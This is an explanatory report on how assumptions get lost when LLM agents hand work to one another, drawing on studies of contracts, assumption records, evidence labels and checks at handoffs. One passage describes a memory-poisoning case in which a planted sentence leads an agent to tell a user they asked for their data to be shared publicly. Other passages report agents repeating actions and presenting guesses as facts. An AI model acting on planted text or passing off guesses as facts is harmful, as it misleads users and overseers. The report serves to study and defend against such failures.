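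Most gaps had no serious security consequences. In 114 of the 1,697 gaps (7%), adding the missing condition would have blocked or limited a harmful action. These gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. A small code change stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but 15 faults remained partly open, some because a fix would have required judging meaning. The researchers set aside gaps that could only cause a failed run or poorer results, so the 7% is a poor measure of ordinary mistakes. The list of needed conditions also depends on judgment, so other analysts might have drawn it up somewhat differently.

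### Checking an agent's actions as it works

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) placed contracts between an agent and its tools. Their system, ContrAgent, checks each proposed tool call against rules written in a formal logic that can refer to earlier calls. One rule allows a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and sends the agent the reason.

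Each contract separates what the agent must guarantee from what it may assume about its surroundings, such as that another service supplies valid authorisation. An operator can see whether the agent broke a guarantee or an assumption turned out to be false. Checking a contract involves no model, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, each with a written procedure. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model.

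| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompted procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%). This is good evidence for enforcing a rule in code when the rule is known and concerns something the program can detect.

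The contracts had gaps even though the procedures were in writing. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, ContrAgent caught 75.1%. When they corrected its errors about the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They concluded that the remaining misses came from what the contracts didn't cover.

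ContrAgent could have enforced the use of a key if an agent had been making the shop's charges directly and someone had written that rule. It would not have helped in the original story, where the agent wrote code that made the charges weeks later. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across several agents to future work, so nobody has yet used ContrAgent to apply the assume-guarantee rule at a handoff.

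### Contracts between coding agents

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes SEMAP, a protocol that puts contracts between coding agents. The contract for each role lists the artifacts that role must receive and produce. Messages between agents have a fixed structure, and work moves to the next stage only after it passes verification.

They compared SEMAP with a team of agents built on MetaGPT and had GPT-4o count the failures.

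| Task | Model | Failures without SEMAP | Failures with SEMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions with a description | GPT-4.1-nano | 256 | 92 |
| Short functions with a description | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 34 |
| Whole programs from a one-sentence request | GPT-4.1-nano | 103 | 90 |
| Whole programs from a one-sentence request | DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 29 |

The smallest improvement came where a weak model worked from one-sentence requests, which leave the most for agents to assume. Failures that the judge attributed to under-specification fell only from 48 to 46. With DeepSeek-V3 they fell from 39 to 18, so a stronger model may make better use of the same structure. Mao and colleagues introduced the contracts, the message format and the verification stages together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the contracts.

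SEMAP's contracts also specify which artifacts must exist, but not what must be true of them. The shop's pipeline would have met such contracts, since every role delivered its artifact.

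## What should an agent write down at a handoff, and does it help?

A check that the specification exists would not have helped the shop's implementer. It needed to know that one line of the specification depended on a guess about the payment provider. An assumption record is a short structured note that carries this kind of information along with the work. The designer could have filled one in like this:

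| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Statement | The provider treats repeated charge requests for one order as a single charge. |
| Basis | A guess from how payment systems usually work. The designer has not read this provider's documentation. |
| Alternatives | The provider charges for every request, or merges requests only if they carry the same key. |
| What depends on it | The line "On timeout, resend the charge up to three times", and any code or tests written from that line. |
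| How to check it | Read the provider's rules on retries. Then send two identical charges without a key in the provider's test environment and count the payments. |
| Who may settle it | Nobody at the shop. Only the provider's documentation or a test can show how the provider behaves. |
| Status | Unchecked. Do not write code that resends a charge until someone has done the check. |

The status field holds an instruction as well as a description. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, telling the next agent to stop prevented most forbidden actions, but naming the missing approval without that instruction changed little.

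The field above it separates facts from decisions. How the provider treats repeated requests is a fact, but the owner can decide whether "failed payments" should include timeouts. The designer's other assumption, that a timeout counts as a failure, therefore needs its own record.

Other formats overlap with this one. Wu's AssumptionMiner stores a description of each assumption, the reason for it, the alternatives, the lines of code it affects, a confidence score and a severity rating. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) stores the vague word that hides an assumption, the assumption itself, the risk if it is wrong, and a question for the user. Architecture decision records contain similar information, but people usually write them only for significant decisions. The evidence that such notes help comes from separate experiments that each test only some of the seven fields.

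### Recording where a claim came from

The basis field is there to stop agents from treating a guess as a fact as they pass it on. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sets out strict rules for this in agents that keep a memory between sessions. In the paper's example, an agent reads a document containing a planted sentence claiming that the user prefers to make data public. A later step summarises the document into the user's profile. In the next session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

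Under He and Yu's rules, every stored claim has one of four roles: something the agent observed, something a person reported, a conclusion from other claims, or an unverified guess. Each claim also links to whatever it came from. A guess can become a hypothesis, but nothing that depends on a guess can become an observation or a report, however often agents repeat it. Two claims count as independent support only if they share no original source. If someone withdraws a source, every claim that relied on it loses its standing unless the claim has enough other support.

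He and Yu wrote these rules for claims about an agent and its user, but they would suit the shop's pipeline too. The tester built its simulated provider on the designer's guess. Under these rules, its passing tests therefore depended on that guess and couldn't have turned it into an observation, whereas two real charges in the provider's test environment could have.

A program following the rules handled all 24 of He and Yu's test cases correctly. It blocked or qualified the 19 claims that should not be released unchanged, and released the five that had proper support. A simpler program that checked only a label for each claim's source let 18 of the 19 through. Because He and Yu wrote the cases by hand and supplied the roles as structured data, the result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not whether a model would label its own guesses as guesses.

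### Which assumptions deserve a record?

If a ten-line program involves nearly four open choices, a full specification could easily involve hundreds. If an agent recorded them all, the important ones would be hard to find.

How often a type of assumption appears is a poor guide to how much it matters. In Wu's benchmark, 86% of programs contained assumptions about the input they would receive, and only 3% contained assumptions about security. One of the security assumptions was that MD5, an obsolete method, was good enough to protect passwords. Code that uses MD5 passes ordinary tests because users can still log in.

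A more useful test is how much harm a wrong assumption would do and whether anyone would notice in time. The shop's pipeline chose a ten-second wait and a limit of three resends. Poor values for these would lose a few sales or annoy a few customers, and the owner could easily change them, so a comment beside each number is enough. The assumption about repeated charges needs a full record, because an error there takes customers' money and none of the pipeline's own tests could have exposed it.

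An assumption also deserves more attention if a lot of later work will rely on it, because changing it would mean changing all of that work. This is a reason to expect more from the designer's records than from the reviewer's.

### How AssumptionMiner finds assumptions in code

An agent can only record an assumption that it, or another model, has found. AssumptionMiner looks for assumptions in code and lets a developer change them. It works in five steps:

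1. A model writes code from the user's request.
2. A model receives the request and the code, lists every design decision that the request did not require, and names a realistic alternative to each. It then puts the list into the record format.
3. A program links each record to the lines that carry it out. It searches the code for words from the record and narrows the result to the smallest relevant part.
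4. The developer sees the records as cards coloured by severity, and can confirm one, edit it or pick an alternative.
5. If the developer changes a record, a model rewrites only the linked lines. It sees those lines and up to five lines on either side, and the program puts the new version back into the file.

Wu says that a single step produces both the code and the list of assumptions, but in the published algorithm the second step starts from finished code. This could be convenient at a handoff, because a pipeline could apply the method to code from any model.

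Wu tested AssumptionMiner on 180 short programming tasks, with programs averaging about 11 lines. A reference list contained 676 assumptions for these programs. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference assumptions that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

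F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that listed everything imaginable might have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, and its F1 would be only 0.18.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, same kind of decision | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.810 | 0.468 | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.814 | 0.732 | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.797 | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
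| DeepSeek and Qwen-32B combined | 0.810 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.662 |

The best F1 was 0.816 when an assumption counted as found if the model listed one in the same category, such as "how the program handles errors". A note that the shop's code stops when an order number is missing could therefore count as finding the assumption about timeouts. When the model also had to name the same decision, F1 dropped to 0.66. A handoff needs the stricter standard because the next agent can't check an assumption if the record describes a different one.

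Even the stricter score may overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o wrote the reference list using the same prompt that AssumptionMiner uses, so a model can score well by listing what GPT-4o would list. Two developers reviewed the entries for 30 of the tasks and accepted nearly all of them. But they were judging the listed entries, so a model would lose no points for missing an assumption that GPT-4o had also missed.

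The same problem affects a comparison from Wu's early trials. The prompt that examined finished code reached an F1 of 0.59 on the 30 tasks, while asking the model what questions it would have asked before coding reached only 0.37. The reference list also came from looking back, which gives the first approach an advantage, though looking back at finished work may well reveal more than trying to predict the gaps.

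### When someone changes an assumption

On the assumptions that the developers had reviewed, the standard version of AssumptionMiner linked the record to roughly the right lines only 57% of the time. Using a model for this step raised the figure to 64%.

Wu then changed one assumption in each of the 180 programs. AssumptionMiner altered about 24% of the text on average, compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program and 55% when it rewrote the program from scratch. But only 83.3% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, meaning that Python could at least read them as valid code, compared with 100% for the other methods.

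Most of the failures were cascading edits, in which one change breaks another part of the program. In one case, the developer replaced MD5 with bcrypt, a stronger method for protecting passwords. This change removed lines tied to a second assumption, about what the program should return for a wrong password. AssumptionMiner updated the password-hashing lines but not the lines for the second assumption, which left the two incompatible.

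Wu suggests rechecking every link after each edit. Until a tool does that reliably, it seems safer to use the records to decide what to change and then let a model edit the whole program. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so either way someone has to test how the program behaves, which Wu did not do.

The shop would also have faced a cascade of changes once somebody learned that the provider requires a key. The designer would have had to change the specification's line about resending, the implementer to store a key with each order, and the tester to rebuild the simulated provider. A record that listed only the line in the specification would miss the changes to the implementation and the simulated provider.

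### Marking gaps in requirements and specifications

AssumptionMiner needs finished code, but finding assumptions earlier can save work. HiddenLens looks for them in written requirements, such as "Doctors can update patient records quickly." A small language model flags words that may be vague. For each word, a larger model writes down the assumptions behind it, what could go wrong, what to ask, and three to five possible answers. A person picks one or writes their own, and a program replaces the vague word with it.

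On a set of 312 requirements with 847 listed assumptions, HiddenLens reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the same large model with a plain prompt. Flagging the vague words first added only 0.03. Most of the improvement came from giving the model examples with the reasoning written out, which any pipeline could do with little effort.

The scores are hard to interpret, though. Singh and colleagues used a language model to list the assumptions, so a high score may partly reflect agreement between models. They also counted two sentences as a match when their wording overlapped enough, but such sentences don't always describe the same assumption.

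The rewriting step can also go badly wrong. In one printed example, the program treated "Management" in the name "Hospital Patient Management System" as a vague word and replaced it with "retrieval, updating, and archiving of patient data with 99.9% accuracy".

HiddenLens would probably help less with the shop's specification. Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption as something missing from a requirement, but all their worked examples start from a vague word or phrase, and "Resend the charge up to three times" is precise.

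Some developers already use tools that prompt agents to mark gaps. Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub, has a coding agent write a specification, then a plan, then a list of tasks, and then the code, with each document feeding the next. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) justifies this by noting that a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves a model to guess at possibly thousands of requirements, and that developers often discover the wrong guesses late.

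The specification template, as copied in notex.nvim's *Feature Specification*, has the agent mark each unclear point "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" and add a specific question. The *Spec Kit + Claude Code Usage Guide* gives a limit of three markers per specification. A separate command, described in SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, asks the user up to five questions and writes the answers into the specification.

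These limits keep the list short enough to read, but an agent that finds a fourth unclear point may pick an answer without recording it, which creates an unstated assumption.

Markers in the specification may also come too early to catch some assumptions. The usage guide tells people to leave out technical details, such as the interfaces to other software. A marker in the specification could flag the question of whether a timeout counts as a failed payment. But the agent would probably make its assumption about the provider later, when it writes the plan, so the plan needs markers as well.

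The toolkit is popular, and GitHub's project page lists more than 96,000 stars and over 200 contributors, but the page has no figures on whether the markers lead to better software. The closest evidence is Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, in which a basic template with a heading for assumptions helped only a little and a more detailed one seemed to help much more.

### Does the next model act on the label?

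A record is useful only if it changes what the next model does. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested this in *LaunderBench* with weakly sourced claims. (Shi and colleagues' benchmark of the same name is separate.) In each of 100 scenarios, five web pages repeated a claim about something fictional, for example that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204. All five pages relied on one poor source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. In another 96 scenarios, similar claims were backed by at least two independent, first-hand records.

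A model read the pages, wrote a summary, and then answered a question about the claim without seeing the pages again. In some runs it also received a label classifying the evidence, for example as weak or independent. The table shows how many of the 100 weak claims each model called established.

| Model | Weak claims it labelled correctly | Called established, with the pages | From its own summary | From its summary and its own label | From Claude Opus 4.8's summary and label |
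|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 74 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 72 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 62 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

In the most striking case, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly, yet 76 of the answers from its own summaries called the claim established. Attaching the model's label reduced that number to 3.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgment was lost in the handoff. The third column suggests that this only partly explains the result, because GPT-4o called 72 of the claims established even when it had the pages. It could make the right judgment but mostly didn't unless something made it. Much of the label's value may therefore come from requiring the model to make the judgment at all, which is a reason to make the basis field mandatory.

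The models also needed the conclusion, not just the evidence for it. In a test on 30 of the scenarios, GPT-4o-mini received the pages and a list of which page cited which, but still called 22 of the claims established. When it received the verdict on the evidence, it called none established. So for the shop, a link to the provider's documentation would be a weaker warning than "the designer has not checked this".

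With Opus's labels, all four models accepted all 96 well-supported claims, so the labels did not simply make them doubt everything. A fixed English sentence worked as well as structured data. When Opus wrote the warning into its summary in its own words, the models still rejected all the weak claims but accepted only about 90% of the well-supported ones, because Opus sometimes added other doubts to the summary. Passing the label to the next model unchanged seems to matter most.

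Newer models did much better when they answered from the pages. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called none of the weak claims established, Claude Haiku 4.5 called 2 established, and OpenAI's o3 called 5. Jiao and colleagues did not test these models as receivers in a handoff. The newer models might also write more careful summaries, in which case a label would help less. But even a very good receiver can't recover a claim's source if the summary leaves it out.

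Some of this caution also depended on explicit wording in the weak source that acknowledged its weakness. In another test, every page used the same neutral wording, and only the citations showed that they all relied on one source. Haiku still called 68 of 100 claims established and Sonnet 53, compared with 12 for o3, 4 for GPT-5.5 and none for Opus. An unstated assumption is more like the neutral pages, because nothing in its wording marks it as an assumption.

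### Handing over unfinished work

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of note. In their benchmark, HSC-Bench, GPT-5 started a task and another model took over partway through. The second model received either the most recent part of the transcript or an equally long, structured account of the whole job. GPT-4.1 wrote this account, which listed the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

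In 300 of the 1,039 tasks, the receiver had to find the code relevant to a software problem. The structured account helped all six receiving models. GPT-5.4's F1 score for finding the right lines rose from 0.075 to 0.229. The gains were largest when the first model had come across the relevant file early, so that the file no longer appeared in the recent transcript.

The other 739 tasks were invented conversations, customer orders and coding jobs that the receiver had to continue correctly. The table gives the average share of requirements met and, in brackets, the share of tasks in which the receiver met all of them.

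| Receiver | Recent transcript | Structured account | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% (44.7%) | 92.8% (52.1%) | 94.5% (57.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% (41.1%) | 91.1% (50.2%) | 92.8% (52.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% (35.0%) | 89.5% (47.2%) | 92.7% (55.3%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7% (36.7%) | 89.8% (47.2%) | 92.4% (51.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0% (30.7%) | 85.8% (42.9%) | 90.7% (53.9%) |
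| Kimi K2 | 82.8% (27.5%) | 79.5% (36.5%) | 88.9% (42.2%) |

The structured account raised the average for every model except Kimi K2. Kimi did better on conversations but much worse on customer orders, where it had to use tools. It still completed more tasks perfectly, but its failures were more serious.

The gains in perfectly completed tasks depend on the exact requirements. When Li and colleagues also required the receiver to report an order's status correctly in a particular field, only GPT-5.4 kept its gain. The other five models did worse with the structured account than with the recent transcript, though most of the new differences were small enough to be due to chance.

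Every model did best with the full history, so an agent should probably pass it on if it fits in the context window, or at least keep it where the next agent can look things up. But GPT-5.4 did better still when Li and colleagues gave it the correct current state of each task, meeting every requirement in 85.3% of tasks, compared with 57.9% with the full history. This comparison favors the correct state, which includes the answers the grader was looking for. Still, it suggests that an accurate record can save the next agent from having to work out the current state of the task.

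A prose summary did worse than either the recent transcript or the structured account. GPT-5.4 met 87.3% of requirements with a prose summary, slightly less than with the recent transcript. The length limit cut many of the summaries short, but on conversation and order tasks where the summary was complete, the structured account still scored about 3 points higher.

The benchmark provides less evidence about assumptions, which made up only a small part of the accounts. The closest item was the working hypothesis in a coding job, the first agent's unproven idea of what was wrong. Receivers reported it correctly 75.6% of the time with the recent transcript and 78.8% with the structured account. Reports of what the tests had shown improved far more, from 12.6% to 38.9%. An account that preserves events well may therefore preserve a guess only slightly better than the transcript does.

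Receivers did not always act on what they had been told, either. In one order task, the handoff account recorded that the first agent had already updated the customer's address, but DeepSeek and Qwen updated it again. This happened in only 2 of the 114 runs that Li and colleagues examined. Updating an address twice usually does no harm, but repeating a payment would charge the customer again.

### Unread lists, unnoticed assumptions and false authority

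The most practical objection to assumption records is that nobody will read them, as happened with the note about crashes in the xv6 project. Limits like Spec Kit's can help, and so can colouring each record by severity, as AssumptionMiner does. Putting the note where the next agent will need it may help even more. In the shop's specification, for example, "Unchecked: do not build this yet" belongs beside the line about resending.

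Models can handle longer lists than people can, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models also become less reliable as a list grows. Labels worked very well in LaunderBench, but each handoff contained only one claim and one label, and Jiao and colleagues did not test longer reports. We shouldn't expect labels to work as well in a pipeline that passes on fifty records.

A model can't list an assumption it never noticed, so a handoff note can be incomplete even when the model lists every assumption it knows of. In AssumptionMiner, the smallest model was as precise as the larger ones but found less than half of the reference assumptions. Combining two models raised recall from about 0.75 to 0.82, so a second model can catch some of the assumptions the first one misses, though both can still miss the same ones.

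The models had particular trouble with choices that leave little trace in the code. In one program, the line `users = {}` meant that all user accounts would disappear when the program stopped, and the model missed this because nothing in the line refers to storage. The shop's missing idempotency key would be even harder to spot, since there is no line of code for it. An agent could start from the outside systems the work relies on instead of the work itself, listing each one (here, the payment provider) and writing down what has to be true of it. Weng and colleagues did something similar when they had an agent work out what a program needed before seeing its code.

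Records can also do harm by making a guess look official. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label how well supported each of the 100 weak claims was, and it wrongly marked 41 as well supported. The four receiving models then called the claim established in 159 of 164 answers when the label was wrong, and in none of 236 when it was right.

For these older models, a wrong label was not much worse than no label, since they classified most weak claims as established anyway. A wrong label could do more damage to a model that would otherwise have been careful. An invented safeguard would be especially dangerous. In one of Wu's examples, the extracted record included a one-hour limit on login sessions, although the code had no such limit. An agent that relied on this record might not add one.

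HiddenLens creates a similar risk when it replaces "quickly" with "within 200 ms". The rewritten requirement doesn't show that a model suggested the number, so the next agent can't tell it apart from a number the hospital needs. Keeping the basis field attached would help. So would the rule against turning guesses into observations, provided that an agent has to cite a source or test that doesn't depend on the same guess before changing a record from "unchecked" to "checked".

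It also matters which model fills in the records. Jiao and colleagues asked 20 models to label both weak and sound claims, and nine got every one right. Mistral 7B also labelled every weak claim correctly, but only because it called nearly everything weak, including 95 of the 96 sound claims. A test that used only weak claims would have missed this. The accurate models weren't all expensive. GPT-5 mini, one of the nine, cost about $1.40 per thousand scenarios, compared with $11.30 for Opus.

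## When should an agent ask, check, or keep the work in one place?

An assumption record leaves the open question for someone else to settle. The shop's designer could instead have asked the owner, tried two charges in the provider's test environment, or written the code itself rather than handing off a specification. Each of these takes time, and an agent that did all of them for every open choice would get little done.

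### What a check is worth

One rule covers both a question to a person and a test of the outside world. Let *p* be the chance that the assumption is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, *S* the cost saved by finding out now, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *S* > *c*

The rule comes from comparing the expected loss with and without a check. Suppose an assumption is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong assumption causes a loss of *L* if it surfaces later or *F* if the agent fixes it now. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. A check adds a loss of *c* and catches a wrong assumption with probability *d*. If it misses, the later loss remains, so the expected loss with a check is *c* + *p*(*dF* + (1 − *d*)*L*). Checking gives the smaller expected loss when *pd*(*L* − *F*) is greater than *c*, where *L* − *F* is the saving *S*.

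The table applies the rule to the shop, with invented numbers. The first two checks are about the assumption that the provider merges repeated charges. The third is about the name of the file where the shop logs its retries.

| Check | Chance the assumption is wrong | Chance the check reveals it | Cost saved by finding out now | Expected saving | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send two test charges without a key | 30% | 95% | €2,000 | €570 | €5 |
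| Ask the owner how the provider behaves | 30% | 5% | €2,000 | €30 | €10 |
| Ask the owner what to call the log file | 20% | 100% | €1 | €0.20 | €10 |

The owner would certainly know which file name they prefer, but the agent should just pick one because renaming a file later takes almost no effort. The test charges are worth making as long as the chance of a wrong assumption is above about 0.3%, so the 30% estimate doesn't need to be accurate.

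The two checks on the provider also overlap. If the test charges reveal no problem, the chance that the assumption is wrong falls from 30% to about 2%. Asking the owner as well would then cost €10 to save an expected €2. But only the owner can say whether "failed payments" should include timeouts, so the agent should ask about that.

For the shop's own tests, which never touched the real provider, *d* was zero.

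The rule doesn't account for false alarms. If a check sometimes rejects a correct assumption, the needless rework counts against using the check. This can matter a lot with model reviewers, since the strictest ones in Cuadron and Gupta's tests often rejected correct code.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea behind such rules, the value of information, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Recent systems apply it to language models. REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), drafts several possible questions and several possible actions. It then compares the best question with the best action, and asks only if the question has the higher estimated value after subtracting a penalty for asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no information value if no possible answer would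 change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its later options are. "Shall I continue?" is such a question when the user has already said yes.

Many agents ask a question whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level. That ignores the stakes, because an agent that is 90% sure about both a file name and a provider should treat the two very differently. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with weighing a question's expected benefit against the burden on the user, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The weighing method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and scored up to 1.36 points higher on the paper's measure of net benefit when questions were a heavy burden.

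Writing an assumption down takes little effort but doesn't show whether it is true. It makes a later check easier and more likely, so it suits cases where the agent can't check for itself. For example, a designer without access to the provider's test environment can note the assumption for an implementer that has access and can test it.

An agent can't apply the rule to an assumption it hasn't noticed, and models rarely ask even about gaps they can recognise. Developers can instead do the calculation in advance for whole classes of action. Any step that moves money or deletes data has a large *S*, so checking it every time can be worthwhile even if the check seldom finds anything.

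### Guessing first or looking first

Sometimes the easiest check is to act and see what happens. In two simulated worlds, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared this with looking first. In one, an agent had to reach a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms were connected. In the other, it had to move a household object between rooms without a map or a list of what each room contained.

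"Aggressive" agents guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the simulator rejected an action. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as the observed facts allowed, looked at the result, and then planned the next part. Across three models, the two kinds reached the goal about equally often. Conservative agents usually made far fewer failed attempts, but they usually needed more calls to the model.

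Guessing saved few calls when the agents had no information about the building. It saved about 40% of the calls when the researchers supplied accurate statistics, for example, that one room lay west of another in 83% of cases. The conservative agents never received these statistics, so the 40% saving reflects both having the information and acting on it.

In half of the designs, the model wrote its picture of the world into a file and a separate program planned the route. The aggressive versions wrote likely connections into the file as plain facts. Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the statistics almost as facts, although the models did rely more on the stronger ones. The file format is partly responsible, because it has no simple way to express "83%". The route-planning program could not distinguish guesses from observations, and neither could the shop's implementer.

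A mixed strategy often worked well. Among agents that wrote their plans directly, those that began by guessing and switched to looking after a set number of failures had fewer failed attempts than the aggressive agents and made only slightly more calls. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when the agent has reliable knowledge and can easily recover from a mistake, and looking first when failures are serious or irreversible.

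The simulators suited guessing because a wrong move left the agent where it was and immediately produced an error message. But when the shop resent its charge, the provider took the money again without raising an error, so nobody learned the guess was wrong until a customer complained.

### Where to check

Both *d* and *S* tend to shrink as work moves down a pipeline. Changing one line of a specification takes less work than changing the line, the code and the tests, and later stages can make a wrong assumption harder to see.

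Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured the second effect using planted factual errors, which stand in here for assumptions. Their pipeline had four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first stage, Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers across 140 questions, mostly by 15–40%.

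In one of their examples, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer calls the report well reasoned and approves it.

GPT-4o, judging the text without the filings, detected 72.0% of the altered numbers after the first stage, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the fourth. The detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Some of this decline may come from later agents leaving out altered numbers, which could then no longer be detected.

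Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at every handoff. They counted an error as having "survived" if the altered number was still in the final report, even if a check had flagged it.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
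| Reports with no surviving errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the drop in the survival rate from 58.4% to 16.2% to timing alone. But the end check had almost no way to lower it, because it could only flag an error and no later agent was left to fix it. The boundary checks passed a correction to the next agent. A pipeline that sent the flagged report back for repair might do much better than 58.4%, so the comparison supports correcting detected errors as much as it supports checking early.

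Taken separately, the three boundary checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 errors. These rates partly reflect how many of the altered numbers were still in the text, though Singh and Pawar read them as a measure of how far each stage disguises an error. By the third check, only 24.6% of the altered numbers remained. Of the numbers still present at each check, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so errors did become harder to catch, but mainly once the analysis had become prose.

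The boundary checks also lowered the quality score. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number but didn't insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. The model that scored quality had no access to the filings and rated only internal consistency, so a consistent report based on a false number could still score well.

These checks compared each number with reference values, which nobody has for unstated assumptions. GPT-4o's results without the filings are a better guide, but even they may be optimistic, because a default that a model fills in automatically will usually look reasonable, and plausible errors seem harder to catch. In a test of four other models, the best one caught 98% of altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 86% of altered dollar amounts.

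The results still support checking the designer's specification before anyone builds from it. In the shop, the line about resending was easy to question when it was only a line in the specification, but the reviewer saw it after it had been built into working code with passing tests.

### One agent or several

Fewer handoffs also reduce the problem. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has argued for this approach. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan gave the example of two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One might draw a Mario-style background while the other draws a bird from a different game, because each knows only its own instructions.

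Yan argued that every agent should see the full history, including the files that earlier agents read and the actions they took. Agents working in parallel can still make conflicting choices, because they can't see what the others are deciding. Agents that work one after another avoid this problem, but their history eventually outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to select what to keep, but that model may leave out something a later agent needs.

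In the 2025 argument, Yan accepted helpers that only read, for example to find the relevant files, but was more wary of coding tools in which a strong model describes an edit and a cheaper model applies it. The edit often goes wrong because the strong model left out a detail, which is the same problem as the designer's on a much smaller scale.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it now used several agents for some work. The company wrote on its blog that this works when the additional agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code.

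The clearest example is code review. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes submitted by the coding agent Devin, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviewer deliberately starts without Devin's history or the specification. It must work out what the program does from the code, so it can question things that Devin or the user took for granted. Its shorter context may also help it notice details. Devin then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to discard comments that don't apply.

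The shop's reviewer compared the code with the specification. A reviewer that saw only the code would have found a loop that can charge a card four times, and might have asked what prevents duplicate charges.

Cognition's figures come from its own product and don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed or how well it would have done with the full history. Cuadron and Gupta's model reviewers did little better than chance, so a separate reviewer doesn't guarantee a good review.

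Cognition had more trouble with a setup where a fast, cheap model asks a stronger one for help. The cheap model has to recognise when it needs help, and the company's SWE-1.5 was too weak to do this well. Sharing the whole history and asking a broad question, such as what to do next, worked better than asking a narrow one. If the cheap model hadn't read an important file, the most useful answer was to tell it to read the file, but by default the stronger model tended to guess what the file contained.

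Cognition also uses more than one writer for some work. Its agent, Devin, can divide a large task among several copies of itself that work in parallel on separate machines. According to ZenML, one remaining problem is how a copy can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

### Coding, research and the token bill

Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about teams of agents in June 2025, shortly after Cognition first advised against them. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends several subagents to search in parallel. The article changed the mind of the programmer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems. As Willison (2025) quotes it, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to name the board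 members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

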